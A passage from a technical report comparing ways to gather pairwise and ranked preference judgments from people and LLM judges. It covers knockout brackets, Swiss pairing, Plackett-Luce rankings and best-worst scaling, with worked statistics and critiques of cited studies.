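| Full comparison | 28 | 75.67% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With GPT-5.2's answers, double elimination got seven more of the 300 legal-move problems right than single elimination. That difference is too small to justify doubling the number of comparisons. When Guan and Du redrew the single-elimination bracket at random five times, its accuracy ranged from 68.67% to 71.33%, a slightly larger difference than the one between the two formats. On the best-move task, double elimination did better for one model and worse for the other.

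Full comparison had a clear lead. A randomly chosen GPT-5.2 answer was right 57.33% of the time, and single elimination achieved about 69% of full comparison's improvement over that baseline with a quarter of the comparisons. At least one of the eight answers was right in 80% of the problems, so no selection method could score higher than 80%.

Two features of these tasks favour knockout tournaments. The judges' majority preferred the right answer in 87.9% of legal-move comparisons between a right and a wrong one. Most problems also had several right answers among the eight, so another could still win if one was eliminated early. A developer looking for the single best essay doesn't have this second advantage, because no other essay can take its place if it is eliminated.

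*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only one of six solutions to a competition problem had the right answer. That solution was knocked out in the second round, after an LLM judge gave it a 40% chance of being better than a wrong one.

Their larger tests show how much the supply of right answers matters. They took solutions to 30 competition problems from the weakest models on a public leaderboard and used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. When the solutions came from the three weakest models, the knockout was right 9.3% of the time, worse than the 11.2% from choosing at random. Comparing every pair of distinct answers and fitting Bradley–Terry scores was right 27.0% of the time. With solutions from the 30 weakest models, the knockout was right 83.6% of the time and Bradley–Terry 60.7%.

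This is probably because a common answer can enter the knockout many times, while the Bradley–Terry method treated each distinct answer as one candidate. The knockout therefore benefited from agreement among the models as well as from the judge. It also did better than Bradley–Terry on solutions from the full range of models, but in that test Yao and colleagues gave Bradley–Terry only comparisons among the four most common answers.

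### What a bracket reveals about the losers

The main objection to brackets is that a response that loses in the first round could be the second best of eight or the worst. This matters whenever a developer wants to know more than which response is best. But a bracket contains some information about the losers, and a few extra comparisons can add a lot more.

If the rater makes no mistakes, each response is better than those it beat, those that they beat, and so on down the bracket. In a bracket of eight, this puts the winner above seven others, the losing finalist above three, and each losing semi-finalist above one. Seven comparisons therefore settle 12 of the 28 pairs, whereas a best-of-eight pick settles seven. In a bracket of 32, 31 comparisons settle 80 of the 496 pairs.

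The second-best response can have lost only to the winner. In a bracket of eight, the winner beat three responses, so two more comparisons among those three are enough to find the second-best. The total is nine comparisons, well below the 14 or 15 in double elimination, although double elimination also protects against a mistake. To get the complete order, a sorting method called merge insertion starts with the same seven comparisons as a bracket and needs at most nine more.

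Bradley–Terry scores are harder to recover. When each pair is judged only once, no result in a bracket contradicts another, so the fit keeps improving as the scores of winners and losers move further apart. The organiser has to repeat some comparisons or add a penalty for extreme scores.

#### Collecting a score with each comparison

Sandan and colleagues propose another option, Knockout Assessment, in which an LLM judge gives each answer in a pair a mark and the one with the higher mark advances. An answer's final score is the average of its marks across the bracket, so even a first-round loser gets a score.

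Sandan and colleagues compared these scores with human marks on two datasets, 1,120 answers to university exam questions and 2,100 translations. Three Llama models acted as judges. The average correlation with the human marks was 0.405 when each model marked every answer separately and 0.475 in a bracket that showed each pair in both orders. For the largest model on translations, however, the correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268 with the bracket.

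If extra comparisons make scores more accurate, answers that advance should be scored more accurately than first-round losers. This was true for exam questions, where the average correlation was 0.56 for answers that advanced and 0.48 for first-round losers. The opposite was true for translations, where the averages were 0.15 and 0.23 respectively. Neither result isolates the effect of the extra comparisons, because answers that advance differ from those that lose and may be harder or easier to tell apart. The study also didn't test whether averaging several separate marks for each answer would work as well as the bracket.

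#### Brackets for the best and the worst

The most useful evidence from people comes from *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,510 faculty members at US universities about where they would prefer to publish. Each respondent chose a set of journals and conferences, typically about 15, and then compared pairs from it. The survey collected 163,002 comparisons, an average of 46 per person.

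The first round paired the venues at random. The winners continued in an ordinary knockout until only one was unbeaten. The losers went into a reverse knockout, in which a venue left as soon as it won, until only one had never won. This losers' bracket identifies the bottom of the list, whereas the one in double elimination gives the favourites another chance. Finding the top and bottom items this way takes 10 comparisons for eight items and 22 for 16.

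After the brackets, the survey software estimated a ranking. It then paired each venue that had fewer than three comparisons with the venue closest to it in rank. The respondent could stop once every venue had three comparisons, or continue until no pairs were left.

About 300 people continued to the end, so the researchers could check partial rankings against complete ones. They refitted each person's ranking using only the first part of that person's answers, then did the same with the answers in random order. The rankings based on the survey's own order approached the final ranking faster and predicted the remaining answers better. So for these respondents, starting with brackets was a good way to learn about the whole list, not just the winner. The later comparisons between closely ranked venues may account for some of the advantage.

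The respondents were also unusually reliable raters. Only 3.3% of their answers contradicted the ranking fitted to their own comparisons, and 55.7% of people had no contradictions. The design makes contradictions less likely because a bracket alone can't produce a cycle, but most people answered far more questions than the brackets required. They were judging familiar journals by name, and the contradictions tended to involve the journals they liked less. A rater reading eight unfamiliar responses will probably make more mistakes, including in the comparisons that decide the winner.

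## The case for Swiss pairing

One wrong judgement can eliminate the best response from a knockout, but in a Swiss tournament that response only misses a point and can recover in the remaining rounds. Every response stays in until the end, so weak responses are compared as often as strong ones, and the organiser gets some evidence about the whole list.

### Three rounds with eight responses

Swiss pairing comes from chess. *Basic Principles of Swiss System Tournaments*, issued by the international chess federation (FIDE), awards one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so raters can keep the "tie" button, which a knockout can't have. Participants meet others with the same score, whom FIDE calls a score group, or with the nearest score if necessary.

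Suppose A is the best response, B the second best and so on down to H, and the rater makes no mistakes. The first round pairs the responses at random, and the tournament might go as follows, with the winner of each comparison listed first.

| Round | Comparisons | Score groups after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–F, B–C, D–H, E–G | 1 point: A, B, D, E; 0 points: C, F, G, H |
| 2 | A–B, D–E, C–G, F–H | 2 points: A, D; 1 point: B, C, E, F; 0 points: G, H |
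| 3 | A–D, B–E, C–F, G–H | 3 points: A; 2 points: B, C, D; 1 point: E, F, G; 0 points: H |

Chess organisers often break ties with the Buchholz score, which FIDE defines as the sum of the opponents' scores. This favours participants who faced stronger opponents. B's opponents were C, A and E, who finished with 2, 3 and 1 points, so B has a Buchholz score of 6. C and D have 4 each, so B takes second place and C and D remain tied for third. Among the responses with one point, E and F remain tied with 5 each, ahead of G with 3. The final order matches the true one except for these two ties.

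A less fortunate draw gives a worse result:

- Round 1: A–C, B–D, E–F, G–H
- Round 2: A–B, E–G, C–D, F–H
- Round 3: A–E, B–C, F–G, D–H

A again has three points, but now B, E and F have two and C, D and G have one. Buchholz scores put E, the fifth-best response, in second place, and D, the fourth best, in seventh. The rater has established that B is better than C and C better than D, and that E is better than F and F better than G. But the rater has not compared B, C or D with E, F or G, so the points and Buchholz scores give only a guess at how to combine the two groups into one ranking. A fourth round would have to compare B with E, because A has already been compared with both.

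If the number of responses is odd, FIDE's *Basic Rules for Swiss Systems* (2025) give one of them a bye each round, which normally counts as a win. An organiser who fits Bradley–Terry scores should leave out the byes, since no rater made a judgment.

### Why close comparisons are informative

Swiss pairing matches responses with similar records because the results of their comparisons are hard to predict. In the Bradley–Terry model, these comparisons give more information about the difference between the two responses' scores. The amount of information is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response is preferred, and it is highest when either response is equally likely to win.

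Let $d$ be the difference, so that the first response wins with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and let $y$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The logarithm of the probability of the answer is

$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

and its slope with respect to $d$ is $y-p$. A large slope means that the answer gives a strong reason to revise the estimate. With probability $p$ the slope is $1-p$, and otherwise it is $-p$, so its average square is

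$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. It is highest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.25.

With $m$ comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 comparisons if the responses are evenly matched, 21 if the better one wins 75% of the time, 44 if it wins 90% of the time and about 400 if it wins 99% of the time. An organiser who randomly pairs responses that vary widely in quality will therefore use many judgments on questions with obvious answers.

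Swiss pairing helps much less when the range of quality is narrow. In the taste test of eight coffees, the fitted scores imply that the best coffee would beat the worst about 70% of the time. Even this pair, the most uneven of the 28, provides 84% as much information as an evenly matched one. Swiss pairing would therefore have helped those tasters very little, and it would probably help little with eight similar responses from one model.

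The formula also covers only the difference between the two responses compared. If an organiser compared only neighbours in the true order, the estimated gap between the first and last of eight responses would combine the errors from seven separate estimates. A Swiss tournament partly avoids this because its early rounds pair responses before their records have separated them.

### Swiss InfoGain in simulation

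Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos based a pairing rule on $p(1-p)$ in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (November 2025). They simulated 100 items and tested eight methods with budgets from 500 comparisons (ten per item) to 20,000 (about four full round-robins). The methods included random pairs with Bradley–Terry scores, random pairs with Elo ratings, an ordinary Swiss tournament, and full comparison scored by wins. Elo ratings, best known from chess, go up or down after each result in proportion to how surprising it was.

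Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's best method, Swiss InfoGain, calculates $p(1-p)$ for every possible pair in each round and favours the pairs with the highest values. With a small budget, it recovered the items' true values significantly better than any other method. It also needed fewer comparisons than random pairs with Bradley–Terry scores, which they describe as standard practice. With a large budget, comparing every pair and counting wins also did better than that standard practice.

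In these experiments, a formula generated every answer from a single true value for each item, without a person or LLM judge. The answers therefore had no underlying cycles, no preference for long responses and no lasting disagreements between raters. These conditions are ideal for any method that places all items on one scale.

It is also unclear how often the simulated rater made mistakes, because the win probabilities stated in the paper do not match its printed formula. The paper converts its Bradley–Terry estimates to a scale with a standard deviation of 200 points. If the true values are on that scale too, a rater following the paper's Bradley–Terry formula would pick an item that is 10 points better practically every time, whereas one following the usual Elo formula would pick it 51% of the time, which is close to guessing.

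The number of comparisons is also uncertain. The paper gives about 550 for Swiss InfoGain in one experiment and an average of under 2,500 in another. At 50 comparisons per round, that means 11 rounds in the first and up to 50 in the second. Swiss InfoGain could therefore save nearly 90% of the 4,950 comparisons in a single full round-robin, or only about half. The printed procedure doesn't resolve this, because it goes through every pair in each round, which would take at least 4,950 comparisons each time.

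The standard method may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper fits Bradley–Terry scores in 20 small steps, which cover only about 40% of the distance to the best-fitting scores when each item has ten comparisons. The result is partway between wins minus losses and a proper fit, so it doesn't fully correct for the strength of each item's opponents. Random pairs with Elo ratings are a fairer comparison, but the paper specifies a minimum step size only for Swiss InfoGain, which suggests that this method's rating steps shrink over time. Smaller steps can make ratings steadier whichever pairs the organiser chooses.

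#### How Swiss pairing could do better than full comparison

A Swiss tournament could match the true values more closely than full comparison if it allows rematches. The printed procedure for Swiss InfoGain doesn't rule them out, so a close pair can be judged several times, while a single round-robin judges it once. Without rematches, the full table of results must contain at least as much information as the Swiss tournament, because anyone with the table could replay the tournament by looking up the results.

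The scoring can also give Swiss pairing an apparent advantage. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve and the rater makes no mistakes. Full comparison then gives the 100 items 99, 98, 97 wins and so on, in equal steps. The order is perfect, but the true values are crowded in the middle, so their ordinary correlation with the number of wins is only about 0.98. Swiss points are also crowded in the middle, as in the example, where six of the eight responses finished with one or two points. They could therefore correlate better with the true values while getting more of the order wrong. Scoring the full results differently could remove this advantage without changing the pairs.

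### Swiss tournaments with LLM judges

Several projects in 2026 used Swiss pairing with real text and LLM judges. The three described here all fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. An earlier paper, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a related scheme, SWIM, for judges whose preferences form cycles.

#### Relevance of mathematics problems

The largest saving was in a benchmark for mathematical search engines, described in *SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark used 1,000 mathematics problems, each with 150 candidates that might be related to it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, judged which of two candidates was more relevant. Comparing every pair would have taken 11,175 judgments per problem, or about 11 million in total, while twenty Swiss rounds took 1,500 per problem.

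The Swiss rankings ordered about 700 of the 11,175 pairs (6%) differently from the full rankings. Swiss pairing is well suited to candidates this varied, because random pairs would include many easy comparisons. However, the procedure paired the lowest-scoring candidates first and worked upwards, so the top candidates, which matter most in a search benchmark, were the most likely to get a poorly matched opponent or none at all.

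Two of the researchers also judged 200 examples by hand. Their choices agreed with the full ranking 79.0% of the time, with the Swiss ranking 78.0% of the time and with a ranking from the same number of random rounds 75.6% of the time. The random rounds are a control for the effect of the matching. Swiss pairing's 2.4-point advantage over them amounts to about five examples, and the 95% confidence interval for the full ranking alone runs from 72.8% to 84.1%, so we can't conclude from these judgments that Swiss pairing was better than random pairing.

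#### Jokes from nine models

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, ranked nine language models by the jokes they wrote for 300 news headlines and for a second set of 400 varied prompts. Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, compared the jokes. The table uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and falls by about 0.06 for each pair of models that the two rankings order differently.

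| Schedule | Comparisons per prompt | Average τ across judges and prompt sets | τ with the same judge's full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 36 | 0.889 | 1 |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 0.861 | 0.83 |
| Swiss, two rounds | 8 | 0.806 | 0.72–0.83 |

Ajayi and Mitra rely mainly on the third column, which measures whether rankings agree across judges and prompt sets. The last column, calculated from three sets of published rankings, is a better test of what is lost with the shorter schedules. For Llama's judgments on the headlines, the paper reports a τ of 0.889 between the three-round and full rankings, but its listed ranks give 0.83.

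On the varied prompts, the two judges, Llama and Qwen, agreed perfectly after two rounds, more closely than under full comparison. But HumorGen-7B, a small model trained to write jokes, ranked sixth with both judges, down from third with Llama and fourth with Qwen under full comparison. Agreement between judges can therefore increase while both rankings move away from the full results.

HumorGen-7B's drop also shows how much a short Swiss tournament depends on the correction for opponents. In Llama's two-round results, HumorGen-7B won 64% of its comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 34%, but Gemini had the higher Bradley–Terry score because it had faced stronger opponents. Under full comparison, where both models had the same schedule, HumorGen-7B led Gemini by 61% to 51%, so the correction had gone too far. Hamilton and Tawn found that Swiss pairing also makes bias in the fitted scores harder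 to correct.

To test larger pools, Ajayi and Mitra simulated contestants whose results followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Three Swiss rounds gave a τ of 0.94 with the true order for nine contestants and 0.73 for 100,000. The 0.94 can't be typical of a single tournament with no prior information. It means that at most one pair is in the wrong order, but nine contestants have 362,880 possible orders and the tournament's twelve two-way comparisons have only 4,096 possible outcomes. The simulation probably combined many tournaments or started from an informative order.

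#### Models as counsellors

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan et al., 2026) ranked 12 models on their skill as counsellors. Each model held a session of 40 to 50 turns with each of 100 clients played by another language model. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the sessions on 12 aspects, such as empathy and crisis handling. Four Swiss rounds covered 24 of the 66 possible pairs of models.

In a separate check with six models, Chen and colleagues used 600 comparisons per model for a Swiss tournament and 1,000 for full comparison, and found no significant difference between the final scores. This was an easy test, because those numbers imply that each model faced three of its five possible opponents in the Swiss tournament.

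They also trained a reward model on the tournament results and used it to train an eight-billion-parameter model. On clients used in neither the tournament nor the training, the trained version won 59.5% of comparisons with the original and lost 26.0%. But they didn't compare the reward model with one trained on random pairs, so the improvement can't be credited to Swiss pairing.

#### Judges on close pairs

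The argument from $p(1-p)$ holds only if a judge's choices in close comparisons still depend on quality. Chen and colleagues had two professional counsellors review four aspects of each of 30 cases. The table shows their agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Models compared | LLM judge and each counsellor | The two counsellors |
|---|---|---|
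| Two strong models | 0.58 and 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Two weak models | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.88 |
| One strong, one weak | 1.00 and 0.96 | 0.96 |

The counsellors still agreed well with each other when comparing two strong models, so the models' similarity doesn't fully explain the LLM judge's poor agreement there. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their judge agreed with people on 78.0% of all examples, but on 86.3% of those where the candidates were at least 50 places apart.

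Swiss pairing, by design, gives the judge more of these difficult comparisons. Some of the even splits may reflect an irrelevant habit of the judge, such as favouring whichever text comes first. Chen and colleagues found that the first session won 56.8% of comparisons and the second 37.5%, even though each pair appeared in both orders. They reduced the gap to 47.4% against 46.0% by alternating stages of the two sessions within each comparison. An organiser using Swiss pairing with an LLM judge should therefore test the judge on close pairs, since its average accuracy may be much higher than its accuracy on those pairs.

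### Waiting between rounds

The practical objection to Swiss pairing is the wait between rounds, since one slow rater can delay all the pairings in the next.

An organiser can reduce the number of batches by sending out several random rounds together, then switching to Swiss pairing once the results are in. The first Swiss round is random anyway. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe a procedure of this kind. For 32 responses, the organiser could send 48 random comparisons in the first batch, followed by two Swiss rounds of 16. This takes three batches instead of five, with the same total of 80 comparisons.

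The drawback is that the second and third rounds no longer use the earlier results. About half the pairs in a random second round would match a first-round winner with a first-round loser, which a normal Swiss round avoids. If the responses are similar in quality, this loses little information, because most random pairs are fairly close. If quality varies widely, the random rounds will include more one-sided comparisons, but they will also quickly show which responses are clearly strong or weak.

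A developer with many prompts can also stagger the tournaments, so that raters judge the first round for one group of prompts while the organiser pairs the next round for another. This keeps raters busy but doesn't reduce the number of rounds in each tournament. Waiting between rounds is a much smaller problem with LLM judges. Georgiev and colleagues' 1,000 tournaments were independent, so up to 75,000 comparisons could run at the same time in each round.

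## The case for picking or ranking from a set

A rater can rank eight responses in one sitting, without waiting for other results or seeing the same response again in another pair. If reading is most of the work, a rater who has read several responses should give more than a single judgment about which of two is better.

### The cost of reading

In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each. On average they marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes per pair, so they probably did most of this while reading. Marking passages is easier than ranking, though, and a rater with nine responses may have to reread some of them to put them in order.

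Ranking saves more reading when the prompt is long, because the rater reads the prompt only once. Suppose the prompt contains a 1,000-word article and each response is a 100-word summary. Comparing two summaries means reading 1,200 words, and ranking four means reading 1,400. The ranking covers all six pairs, whereas six raters who each compared one pair would read 7,200 words. With a short question and 500-word responses, the totals are about 2,000 words for the ranking and 6,000 for the six pairs.

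### Implied pairs and bits

Suppose a rater reads responses A, B, C and D and picks A as the best. That settles three of the six pairs, since A is better than each of the others. If the rater also names D as the worst, then B and C are both better than D, and only the order of B and C remains unknown. A full ranking settles all six pairs.

For longer lists, the number of implied pairs overstates how much information the rater has given. A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairs, but the eight pairs of neighbours determine the other 28. Nine responses have $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, so one ranking carries at most $\log_2(9!)$, or about 18.5 bits, while 36 separate comparisons could carry up to 36 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

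### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to larger sets. If each response $i$ in a set $S$ has a score $r_i$, the probability that the rater picks $i$ as the best is

$$P(i \text{ is picked from } S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}.$$

The model treats a ranking as a series of picks: the best of the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, multiply the probabilities of these picks. If $r_{(k)}$ is the score of the response in place $k$, the probability of a ranking of $K$ responses is

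$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}.$$

With the earlier scores of 2.1 for A, 1.0 for B and −0.1 for C, a rater picks A 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%. With A removed, the rater picks B over C with probability 0.75, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.69 × 0.75, or 0.52. For two responses, both formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

The model also lets us compare how much information different answers give. For a single comparison, the information about the score difference was $p(1-p)$. For a set, we can add up $p(1-p)$ over all the responses on screen. Two evenly matched responses give 1/2. Four evenly matched responses each have a one in four chance of being picked, which gives 3/4, so a pick from four is worth 1.5 separate comparisons. A ranking of four adds a pick from the remaining three, worth 2/3, and a pick from the last two, worth 1/2. The total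 is 1.92, equivalent to about 3.8 separate comparisons.

| Answer | Pairs settled | Maximum bits | Value in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 3 of 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 5 of 6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Best of 9 | 8 of 36 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Ranking of 9 | 36 of 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 |

The last column assumes evenly matched responses. For picking the best and worst, it also assumes that the rater's choice of the worst from the remaining responses follows the same formula with the signs of the scores reversed.

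A single pick always gives less information than two comparisons, however large the set. Saha and Gopalan (2018) prove a more general limit in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*. A method that learns only the winner of each set needs, whatever the set size, a number of picks of the same order as the number of comparisons the Knockout algorithm needs to find an item close to the best. A larger set tests more items at once, but each item wins less often, and these effects cancel out. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for ordering all the items. If raters instead rank the top $m$ items in each set, Saha and Gopalan show that the number of sets can fall by a factor of about $m$.

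Reading time is a much stronger argument for rankings than for single picks. With a short prompt, four responses take twice as long to read as two, but a pick from four gives only 1.5 times as much information, while a ranking gives 3.8 times as much. With the 1,000-word article, even a pick is worthwhile, because showing four summaries instead of two adds only 17% to the reading.

### Similar responses and split votes

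Under Plackett–Luce, adding a third response doesn't change how much more likely a rater is to pick A than B. This assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails when two responses are nearly the same. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the picks. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' picks and leave "dog" with half, but the model predicts a third for each option.

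When raters pick one answer from a set, similar answers can split the vote and reverse what a reward model learns. Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Each set contained one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of raters preferred GPT-4's answers, the reward model trained on their picks gave GPT-3.5's answers higher scores. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the informative style and divide their picks equally among the three GPT-4 answers. Each of those answers then gets about 23% of the picks, while the concise answer gets 30%.

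A full ranking can avoid this problem if the developer splits it into pairs and fits Bradley–Terry to them. In the same example, 70% of raters would place each informative answer above the concise one, so every such pair would still favor the informative answer 70 to 30. The alternative is to fit the whole Plackett–Luce formula. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the right scores when the model is correct, and that with large samples the whole formula needs less data for the same precision. For evenly matched responses, splitting requires only about 7% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine. The extra rankings seem worth collecting to protect against near-duplicates, which are common when one model writes all the responses.

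*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested both methods with an AI judge. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing a task. The researchers trained reward models on the rankings, then used those models to train the robot. Across three tasks and three list lengths, they found no significant difference between the two methods after correcting for the number of tests.

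Longer lists didn't reliably help either. On a button-pressing task, robots trained from split rankings succeeded 36% of the time with lists of three, 45% with lists of four and only 7% with lists of five. With the same number of queries but only two images in each, they succeeded 38% of the time. Each figure averages only five training runs, which varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from longer lists.

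### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, people pick the best and worst items from a small set, usually of four. Louviere developed the method in 1991, drawing on earlier work in mathematical psychology. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) applies it with a language model as the annotator. The paper presents the method as a way to avoid both people's inconsistent use of rating scales and the excessive number of judgments needed to compare every pair.

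Each item appears in several sets, and its score is

$$\frac{\text{times chosen as best} - \text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

In survey research, Louviere and colleagues found that this simple count gives results similar to those of more complex statistical models. According to *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best-Worst Scaling* (2017), 1.5 to 2 questions per item are enough for reliable scores. For 100 items, that means 150 to 200 questions, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

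The main experiment in language annotation is reported in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). It measured how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Online workers rated each term on a nine-point scale, and workers also chose the most positive and most negative terms from sets of four. Both methods used about 64,000 annotations, with each pair of best and worst choices counted as one.

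To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split each method's annotations into two halves, ranked the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. When the same worker rated a term twice on the scale, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

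Best–worst scaling matched the rating scale's 0.95 with 30% as many annotations, but this saving depends on the items being quick to read. In each half, the rating scale needed ten annotations per term, each showing one term. Best–worst scaling needed three per term, each showing four, so its workers had to read 12 terms for every ten under the rating scale. The saving could disappear for long responses. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also didn't test paired comparisons, so their result supports relative judgments over ratings, but not sets of four over pairs.

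A more thorough version repeats the best–worst questions over several stages to refine the ranking. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Baby Bear* that this produced robust rankings from online workers but was too expensive for large-scale tasks.

### Picks in 2019 and rankings in 2022

OpenAI used both picks and rankings in its early work on training language models from human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four responses. They reasoned that offering more options spreads the time spent understanding the prompt over more responses. They trained their reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula for a pick. About 5,000 picks were enough to train a model to continue a text in a chosen style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

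The raters often disagreed. When judging sentiment and summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the similarity of the responses, which all came from the same model.

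*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT. The researchers used rankings to collect comparisons faster, since each one implies 6 to 36 pairs. The training set for their reward models had 33,000 prompts, so the rankings could have implied about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

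These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If that figure counts pairs, where guessing gives 50%, they were 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 2019 researchers agreed on 60% of their picks from four, where guessing gives 25%, so they were 47% of the way. The comparison is rough because the tasks and people were different, but it gives no sign that choosing from four made careful raters less consistent.

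### Why the implied pairs caused overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the pairs implied by each ranking into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the dataset, so the model adjusts to the same text eight times in one pass. It can then learn a score for that particular text, which helps with all eight pairs but not with judging new responses.

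Keeping each ranking's pairs in one batch avoids this, because the model scores each response once and makes one update from the average penalty. For a ranking of $K$ responses, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{w \text{ above } l} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}},$$

where the sum covers every pair and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses. According to Ouyang and colleagues, this stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saves computation, because the model processes nine texts instead of two for each of 36 pairs, or 72. Lambert points out another benefit of averaging: prompts with more responses no longer dominate the training. Without it, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

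*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) converted people's ratings into every possible pair, then stopped training before the end of the first pass because so many pairs shared a text. The early Starling models avoided splitting rankings into pairs by using the Plackett–Luce formula, which applies to whole rankings.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, using scales for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. They converted each scientist's ratings into a ranking and trained a reward model on the four pairs of neighbouring hypotheses, leaving out the six pairs that follow by transitivity, such as first over third. When they added those six, accuracy rose to about 90% on the training data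 but was below 60% on the test data. With only the neighbouring pairs, their biology model was right on 69% of test pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability.

This may be the same problem that Ouyang and colleagues had. Each hypothesis appears four times when the data contain all ten pairs, but only once or twice when they contain only neighbours. The result therefore doesn't show that implied pairs are harmful if the developer groups them. Leaving them out also removes the pair of first and last, which is usually the most reliable, and keeps only neighbours, which are the closest pairs and the ones a scientist is most likely to have in the wrong order.

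### How a ranking differs from full comparison

A ranking gives every response the same opponents, as full comparison does, but its implied pairs can't contain a cycle. A rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for tone. A rater asked for a ranking still has to put the three in a consistent order, so the developer can't tell this rater apart from one who had a clear order in mind.

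A single misreading can also affect many pairs. If a rater misunderstands the best of nine responses and puts it last, eight of the 36 implied pairs are wrong. In a full comparison with a different rater for each pair, the same mistake would affect only one. Errors within a ranking are linked, so a developer who treats the pairs as independent will be too confident in the results. For nine evenly matched responses, the true standard errors are about 1.8 times as large as the ones that developer would calculate.

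There is little direct evidence on whether people judge less carefully as lists get longer. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ranking places a greater burden on annotators, and Katkuri and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to rank several candidates that differ only subtly. Neither work measures these effects. Kiritchenko and Mohammad considered the mental effort of best–worst questions too hard to quantify in their study.

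The order of responses is also harder to balance in a list. With two responses, an organiser can show both orders, but four responses have 24 orders and nine have 362,880. Rotating a list of nine puts every response in every position once, but this takes nine rankings and loses most of the saving in reading. Shuffling the list for each rater takes less work. Any habit of favouring the first response will then help different responses, but it will still add noise to each ranking.

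## Finding the best response or ranking them all

A knockout finds one winner with the fewest comparisons, while full comparison and Swiss pairing also give evidence about every other response. Sports researchers have measured how much this difference matters by simulating tournaments between players whose true order is known and checking how much of that order each format recovers. A formula sets the odds of every match, so these studies involve no raters or LLM judges.

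### Nine formats with 32 players

*The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022) simulated nine formats with 32 players, using six sets of win probabilities and a million runs for each set.

| Format | How it works | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Every pair meets once | 496 |
| Double round-robin | Every pair meets twice | 992 |
| Knockout | Losers play on for the lower places | 80 |
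| Triple knockout | The same, with three matches per pairing | 240 |
| Draw and process | Two knockouts with different draws | 160 |
| Eight groups | Round-robins in groups of four, then knockouts | 112 |
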